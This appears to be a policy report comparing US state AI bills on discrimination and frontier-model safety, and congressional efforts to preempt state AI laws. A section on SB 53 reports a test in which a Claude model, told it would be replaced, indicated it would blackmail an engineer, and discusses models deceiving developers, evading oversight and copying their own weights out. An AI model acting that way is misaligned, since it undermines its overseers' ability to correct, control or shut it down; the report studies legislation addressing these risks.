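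In Texas, Republican Rep. Giovanni Capriglione filed a broad AI bill, HB 1709, in December 2024, when his party controlled both chambers and the governorship. Like Colorado's law, it would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. Technology and free-market groups objected mainly to the burden on business, and the bill never reached a floor vote.

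Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025. Both chambers passed it by large bipartisan majorities. Gov. Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It has no high-risk category and requires no impact assessments from private companies. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the law, disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

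The employer in the hiring example would probably not be penalized in Texas. The state would need evidence that someone wanted the program to reject women, and the employer would have no duty to produce the assessment that might reveal the gap. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation. The maximum penalty, $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, is ten times Colorado's, but it does little to deter companies if violations are nearly impossible to prove.

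Dropping the assessments addressed the complaint about cost. The intent requirement went further by changing the law's aim, which no longer includes preventing unintentional discrimination. The remaining rights language was easy for conservatives to support and included a ban on AI built solely to infringe people's constitutional rights. The act lists advancing the responsible development and use of AI as its first purpose and protecting people from AI's risks as its second.

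### Florida's AI bill of rights

Gov. Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed Florida's SB 482, titled "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." Despite its title, much of the bill concerned safety, as this report uses the term, and it had little to do with discrimination. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account with a companion chatbot, and parents could have read their children's conversations, according to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026). The bill would also have barred state offices from using Chinese AI tools.

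The Florida Senate passed Governor Ron DeSantis's AI safeguards bill 35–2 on March 4, 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, did not bring it to the floor and tied the House's position on AI to the White House's, News From The States reported. White House officials had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. They did so even though President Trump's executive order exempts child-safety measures.

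DeSantis put the subject on the agenda of a special session in April and pressed the House to act, predicting that voters would ask, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" (*DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*, Florida Phoenix, 2026). The Senate passed a refiled version 37–1 on April 28 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Perez again declined to take it up, this time because nobody had filed a bill before the session began.

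That procedural reason cannot explain why the House had ignored the bill in March. White House pressure could plausibly explain both refusals, but so could a feud between the House and the governor. Under Perez, the House opposed most of the governor's ideas, according to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026), and in April it also dropped a DeSantis proposal on vaccines. Opponents in the House had little need to attack the bill's aim or cost, because they never had to debate it.

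### Comparing the four states

| Bill | Party in control | Duty on companies | Supporters' framing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Democrats | Broad: prevent discrimination, intended or not | Rights | Enacted, replaced before duties began |
| Colorado, 2026 | Democrats | Narrower: notice, explanation, correction, human review | Rights, with assurances to business | Enacted, duties begin January 2027 |
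| Virginia, 2025 | Democratic legislature, Republican governor | Broad, but lighter than Colorado's first law | Rights | Vetoed |
| Texas, 2025 | Republicans | Narrow: no intentional discrimination or other listed abuses | Innovation and rights | Enacted |
| Florida, 2026 | Republicans | Chatbot rules, mainly for minors | Rights and child safety | Passed Senate twice, no House vote |

Only legislatures under Democratic control passed a broad duty against discrimination, and the one AI discrimination law that Republicans enacted requires intent. Comparing these cases therefore cannot separate the effect of party control from the effect of the duty's breadth. A floor vote on HB 1709 in Texas would have shown whether a Republican majority could accept a broad duty, but Capriglione replaced the bill before a vote took place.

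The governor's party may not by itself explain why Colorado's bill became law in 2024 and Virginia's HB 2094 did not. Connecticut's Democratic governor threatened to veto a bill that began as a close match to Colorado's, and Polis signed Colorado's while making much the same complaints as Youngkin. A Democratic governor in Virginia might have signed HB 2094 or asked for a weaker bill.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of framing, because supporters used rights language in all four states and there is no similar bill without it to compare. Florida comes closest to holding other factors constant, since the same party controlled both chambers and the bill had the same title and arguments in each. The Senate approved it almost unanimously and the House refused to take it up, so something other than the framing must explain the difference.

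## Bill records: safety laws for the most powerful AI models

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, each under a Democratic governor and legislature. All three laws demand less of developers than SB 1047, the California bill that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Their supporters also talked more about transparency and less about liability than SB 1047's supporters had. A Republican legislator in Utah introduced a similar bill in 2026, but it failed after the White House opposed it.

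### What SB 1047 would have required

Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, aimed SB 1047 at a handful of companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of more than $10 million.

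The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

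Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown," and write a safety protocol setting out how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, it would have had to give the state an independent audit every year and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

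The attorney general could have sued developers for violations and sought damages. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million.

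Much of this depended on a duty of "reasonable care." After a disaster, a court would have had to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough, partly by comparing them with other developers' precautions. A company could have published its safety plan, followed it exactly and still lost because the plan was poor.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters argued that the state should not rely on companies' promises. Before the Assembly vote, Fortune (2024) explained that Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and that the bill would introduce legal obligations. Supporters also thought waiting was dangerous. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which cosponsored the bill, warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly."

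Opponents argued that legal risk would drive AI development out of California. They worried most about open-source developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify it. SB 1047 required developers to assess what could happen after such modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Once a company has published its weights, it can neither stop others from removing the safeguards nor recall the copies. Opponents expected cautious companies to stop publishing, which would leave universities and startups without models they depend on. The bill partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer," but developers still had to consider modified copies before releasing a model.

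Some opponents also argued on liberty grounds that a ban on releasing a model could be a ban on publishing, because American courts have held that computer source code can be protected speech. The analogy is imperfect because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training process produces a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Courts have not settled whether the same protection applies to weights.

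Critics also objected to measuring danger by computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they warned that the threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with worrying capabilities. The final bill let a state agency update the number of operations but not replace it with a different measure.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Based on the names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against it. Two Republicans voted for it.

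### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. Newsom argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill set strict standards for large systems even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wrote that any such law should rest on "empirical evidence and science."

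Governor Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors." He mentioned innovation several times in his message but did not criticize the shutdown duty or the penalties, or discuss open-source developers or free speech. He may have had objections on these points that he did not state.

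### SB 53 and the turn to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly criticized SB 1047. Their final report appeared in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the report at length.

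The experts compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers concealed what they knew about lung cancer. AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models' risks, the experts argued, so policymakers need access to that knowledge. They recommended publishing risk assessments, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate models. Unlike the argument for SB 1047, this one didn't require legislators to agree on how much care was reasonable, because a transparency law could produce the evidence for deciding that later. It also met Newsom's request for an empirical basis.

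Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

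SB 53 omits SB 1047's release ban, duty of reasonable care, shutdown capability, independent audits and state oversight board. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives expert help with making a pathogen and that the safeguards fail one time in twenty. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release the model if that risk was unreasonable. SB 53 allows the release as long as the company's own framework permits it and the company publishes a summary of its assessment, so a company can comply by setting itself a lax standard and keeping to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

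Legislators weakened the bill further after the experts reported. According to the committee analysis, amendments made "to address opposition concerns" removed audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors. The experts had emphasized independent evaluation, so removing the audits moved the bill away from the report that supposedly inspired it.

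LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 in May 2025, but the bill was much smaller then. The Assembly later added the transparency duties, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The full version passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8 in September. In the Assembly, 89% of those voting supported SB 53, compared with 75% for SB 1047, although an election had changed the membership between the two votes.

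### Who changed sides

Governor Newsom's change of position mattered most. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse the bill. In 2025 it formally supported SB 53. In a letter quoted in the committee analysis, it favored disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Anthropic also said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The company therefore had little to lose from the law, and gained some protection against rivals that might cut back on safety work.

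The main trade groups still opposed SB 53, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the amendments but opposed the bill unless it changed further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom had raised much the same objection to SB 1047, and the sponsors of SB 53 had not resolved it. They had kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test to it.

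### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democrat. The bill required developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it also prohibited them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to a comparison with SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

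Gov. Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had not acted on the bill by mid-October, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). PYMNTS reports that Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign bills on this condition, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year.

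New York's amended act dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, it places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and it defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It kept New York's stricter 72-hour deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

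Thus both houses had approved the stronger text, and the governor obtained the weaker one.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, borrows heavily from the California and New York laws. It also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), a duty that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours.

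The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to anintent (2026), a blog citing NBC News. Particle News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effects on open-source work. Gov. JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6 and presented Illinois as a leader in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

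The audit checks only whether a company has complied with the act, including the company's own published framework. The act does not say how safe a model must be. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Utah's bill and the White House

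Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, combined frontier safety with child safety in HB 286. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) followed SB 53 closely, with the same computing threshold, nearly the same revenue threshold and a similar list of catastrophic risks. It would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. The penalties matched those in Illinois.

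A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously (Mintz, 2026). On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Republican majority leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo does not specify which provisions were unacceptable.

Supporters replied with safety and federalism arguments. Parents campaigning for online safety called HB 286 "the bare minimum" and said the bill would not tell companies how to build their systems, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said regulation should be left to the states. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*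 (2026) told conservatives that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no right to sue.

Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside, and it never got a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reports. The order of events suggests that the memo mattered, since a committee had just approved the bill without dissent. But the bill did not fail a recorded vote, and the White House has given only general reasons. Officials told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*) that they favored protecting children but wanted the rules to come from Washington. Federal proposals to override state frontier laws rest on the same federalism argument.

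### The bills side by side

| Bill | Main duties on developers | Maximum penalty | Floor votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk, audits, 72-hour reports | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Assembly 48–16; Senate approved next day | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Publish and follow own framework, summarize risks, 15-day reports | $1 million | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Enacted |
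| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Safety plan, no deployment at unreasonable risk, 72-hour reports | $10 million, then $30 million | Passed both houses | Signed on condition of changes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow own framework, 72-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Passed both houses | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Publish and follow own framework, 72-hour reports, yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | In force from January 2027 |
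| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Publish and follow safety and child protection plans, 15-day reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Set aside in the House |

### Where the alignment concern survives in the text

One might expect sponsors to have dropped loss of control, the most speculative-sounding risk, to get these bills passed. Wiener did the opposite. SB 1047's findings referred only to AI "not properly subject to human controls," whereas SB 53's findings name "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, addresses the alignment concern in four operative clauses:

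- Section 22757.11(c)(1)(C) counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the sources of catastrophic risk.
- Section 22757.11(d)(3) makes loss of control a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Section 22757.11(d)(4) does the same for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.
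- Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the company's framework to cover risks from models used inside the company, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms."

The last clause reflects a warning in the experts' report that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive and to evade oversight. The committee's staff also described to legislators a test in which a Claude model, told that it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer in charge. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 the day after the committee hearing. So explicit discussion of misaligned AI did not prevent passage, though the vote does not show whether it helped.

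Section 22757.11(d)(3) applies only if someone is hurt. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy within an hour, before anyone was hurt, the company would have to report the event only if the model had used deception in a way that met the conditions of (d)(4). Utah's bill was broader. Proposed section 13-72b-101(10) would have made the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk, reportable even if nobody was hurt.

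Section 22603(a)(2) of SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 has no such requirement, but it does require large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight.

### Better framing or weaker duties

The later bills may have succeeded because transparency was a more persuasive argument than liability, or because the bills required less of companies. These explanations are hard to separate because a bill's framing partly describes what it requires. For example, Wiener could not honestly have presented SB 1047 as a transparency bill while it still banned releases.

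The innovation framing was not new to SB 53. SB 1047's full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its findings opened by praising California's leadership in AI. SB 53 opens with almost the same sentence. Wiener was therefore repeating an earlier argument when he told the committee in 2025 that "safety does not stifle success."

New York provides better evidence than California that weaker duties help explain why the governors signed these bills. Legislators had already passed the RAISE Act as a safety measure, and its subject and purpose stayed the same during the negotiations with Hochul. The ban and the penalties changed, and she signed it. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 even though his main written objection to SB 1047 applied equally to it, since SB 53 also covers only the largest models. Either that objection was less important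 than his veto message implied, or it mattered less once the duties were light. Both readings favor weaker duties as an explanation.

But the new framing may still have helped. A governor who has vetoed one safety bill needs a reason to sign the next, and Newsom could say that SB 53 followed the advice of experts he had chosen. Anthropic used that argument in its letter. Newsom might have vetoed the same modest bill if Wiener had presented it in 2025 as a second attempt at SB 1047.

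Legislators will sometimes accept more duties than the minimum, as they did in Illinois, where the bill lost no House votes over its audit requirement. But by then large developers already had to prepare for similar laws in two other states, so the extra burden was smaller than it would have been in 2024. Two leading companies supported the bill, and newer models had given legislators more reason to worry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging agreement on published safety frameworks and notes that recent advances in capabilities had renewed attention to the risks. Any of these changes could explain the vote, even if the arguments were no better and the bill no weaker.

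Utah's HB 286 did not pass, even though it was framed as a transparency bill and imposed light duties. It resembled a law that had passed easily in California, and its sponsor belonged to the party in power, but the White House opposed it.

Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had majorities in their legislatures, so if the later changes in California and New York were needed at all, they were needed to satisfy the governors. Weaker duties are the more likely reason that Hochul signed, and probably a large part of the reason that Newsom did. No legislature in these five cases voted on a bill that kept SB 1047's release ban and shutdown duty but came with the new argument, so the effect of framing cannot be isolated.

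## Bill records: votes in Congress on blocking state AI laws

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium, passed the House in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The second, through the annual defense bill, also failed, and President Trump turned to an executive order. Hung calls the Senate vote a clear rejection of a federal moratorium, but the Senate had been much more evenly divided hours earlier.

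### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that a "patchwork" of state laws was holding back American companies. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. At a hearing in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with fifty sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

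A company that sells one product nationwide can build a separate version for each state or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Building separate versions is expensive, especially for a small company, which has fewer sales to cover its legal costs. Following the strictest rules lets one state's legislature set rules for people who did not elect it. House Speaker Mike Johnson added a national security argument, saying the country could fall behind China if "deep blue states" smothered AI with regulation (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

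Counts of state AI laws differ. The Markup cites Stanford researchers who found 131 in 43 states since 2016, while Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the total at nearly 100, with almost 1,000 more proposals pending. Neither count measures how many of the laws conflict, and a ban on deepfakes of candidates and a rule on insurance pricing, for example, seldom apply to the same company.

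The argument also has a logical gap, because it supports a single national rule, while the moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating a national one. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, adds that some of the companies complaining about the patchwork had opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced a patchwork of state laws (Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

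Supporters replied that the pause would push Congress to act. Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, called it a "hand-forcing mechanism," according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that state legislators had resisted a federal privacy law because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks," and that the same would happen with AI if Congress waited. But a pause could also remove the pressure on Congress, since companies content with no rules would have less reason to want a federal law.

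### The House vote

The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but exempted those that impose criminal penalties. The House Rules Committee had rejected an attempt by Rep. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium.

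The vote is poor evidence of what House members thought about AI. The bill ran to 1,037 pages, most of them about taxes and spending, and leaders brought the final version to the floor at 10:40 p.m. the night before the vote. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later said she had not known about the moratorium and "would have voted NO" if she had, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). If Greene had voted no, the bill would have failed 214–215, but Republican leaders would more likely have dropped the moratorium to save the tax cuts.

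### Broadband money and the five-year compromise

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Republicans avoided this by using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision in such a bill must directly affect the federal budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband grants. States that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

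This gave opponents a new objection. On June 25, Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, warned that Cruz's wording put $42 billion in existing broadband grants at risk. On June 27, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on rules, approved the provision on the condition that it apply only to a new $500 million fund, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025).

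On June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy artists' voices without their consent.

| Version | Length | States covered | Main exemptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties | Passed as part of the budget bill |
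| Senate, late June | 10 years | Those accepting new broadband money | General laws, and laws that help AI deployment | Removed 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Those accepting new broadband money | The same, with child safety and likeness laws named | Withdrawn before a vote |

The compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have spared "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child online safety and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." If a state required companion chatbots to check users' ages, a developer could argue that a law written for chatbots was not generally applicable and that age checks were an undue burden. Even if the state won on both points, it would have to go through a lawsuit first.

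If a state took the new money and then broke the condition, the government could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit this to the new money. A state could avoid that risk by declining the new grant. An equal split of the $475 million left after a set-aside would have given each of the fifty states $9.5 million, which California could easily have refused.

The compromise barred AI-specific "documentation" requirements and had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. A state that accepted the money therefore probably could not have enforced a law like California's SB 53, which makes AI developers publish safety frameworks.

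### How the compromise collapsed

Axios (2025) reported that opponents quickly attacked the "undue or disproportionate burden" wording. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," a reference to the law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. Less than a day after making the deal, Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision.

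Early on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, California's governor and "radical leftwing groups." Brown and O'Brien point out that Cruz did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed the moratorium.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested removing his moratorium by an unrecorded voice vote. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike it.

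### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Republicans held 53 Senate seats. Because an amendment fails on a tie, striking the moratorium required at least four Republican votes, even if the other 47 senators all voted for it. Earlier that night, an amendment against a tax credit for private-school scholarships had failed 50–50, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who openly opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes messages sent after Blackburn withdrew from the deal, in which a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium and the conservative activist Mike Davis insisted there were more. On these counts, the outcome may have depended on one or two senators.

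Once defeat was certain, senators who supported the moratorium had good reason to vote against it, because a vote to keep it might anger their governor and give an opponent material for a campaign ad. Young voted to strike it even though he had apparently favored a shorter moratorium, lasting until the end of Trump's term.

Cruz had an obvious motive to say the deal would have passed, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived." Alvarez, another opponent, attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of reconciliation, and warns against assuming that nearly all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

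Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the provision. Mowshowitz's explanation that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle cannot be quite right, since Tillis had voted earlier that night to let an amendment on teachers' expenses go forward.

The roll call shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending the moratorium after it had lost. That is evidence that supporting it had become politically risky, but not that 99 senators were persuaded by the same argument, or by any argument.

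### What the Republican dissenters said

Blackburn's public case was mostly about protecting people. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she warned that technology companies could "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." On the Senate floor, she said that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI copies of performers, while the states had acted.

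Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle. In May, she had said Congress could not impose a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive." In 2026, she drafted a bill that would override conflicting state AI laws.

Greene put states' authority first. Johnson assured her that Congress would regulate AI itself, but she said she would not "destroy federalism" in return for a promise. She also raised safety. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner, she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be able to do within a decade, and she told Caldwell that even AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all." Her worry was close to the alignment concern, but she was talking about unknown capabilities and did not describe a system escaping human control.

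Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27 that they supported "American AI dominance" but rejected a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens." Their federalism argument was also a protection argument, because they wanted state power in order to protect people. One signer, Montana's Greg Gianforte, had signed the country's first right-to-compute law ten weeks earlier. He evidently saw no contradiction between limiting his own state's power over computing and refusing to let Congress limit it.

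Other Republican objections were more practical. Some senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Dissenters also worried about deepfakes and job losses, according to The Markup. Outside Congress, populists such as Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon attacked the moratorium as a "clear giveaway to tech giants," as quoted in Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis went on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty," according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

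Like these Republicans, forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity."

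Trump's position was unclear. Johnson said Trump supported the House text, and Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement." But Axios noted that Trump had never publicly said anything specific about the moratorium. Republicans could therefore oppose it without openly defying him.

### The defense bill

That changed in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Leaders often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress passes it every year. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that Trump now publicly backed the effort.

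Opponents again made much the same arguments. On November 25, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress about scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children and older people (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The next day, House members wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan and a related draft executive order (Matsui, 2025). Several prominent Republicans also objected, including Greene, Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Congress passed the defense bill in December without the provision.

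The defense bill was not protected by reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if all 53 Republicans had agreed, supporters of preemption would have needed seven more senators. United opposition from Democrats could have stopped the provision without any Republican being persuaded, so its failure despite the president's support does not show how strong the arguments against preemption were.

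### What the executive order could do

Trump signed the order in December 2025. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it cannot override state law by itself. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to issue. The order therefore told agencies to use powers they already had. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes their progress by late June 2026, more than three months after the main deadline:

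- The Justice Department had set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the only one of these tasks completed on time.
- The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws or its notice denying some broadband money to states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, was still waiting for Commerce's list.
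- The Federal Trade Commission had not issued its statement on when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state law.

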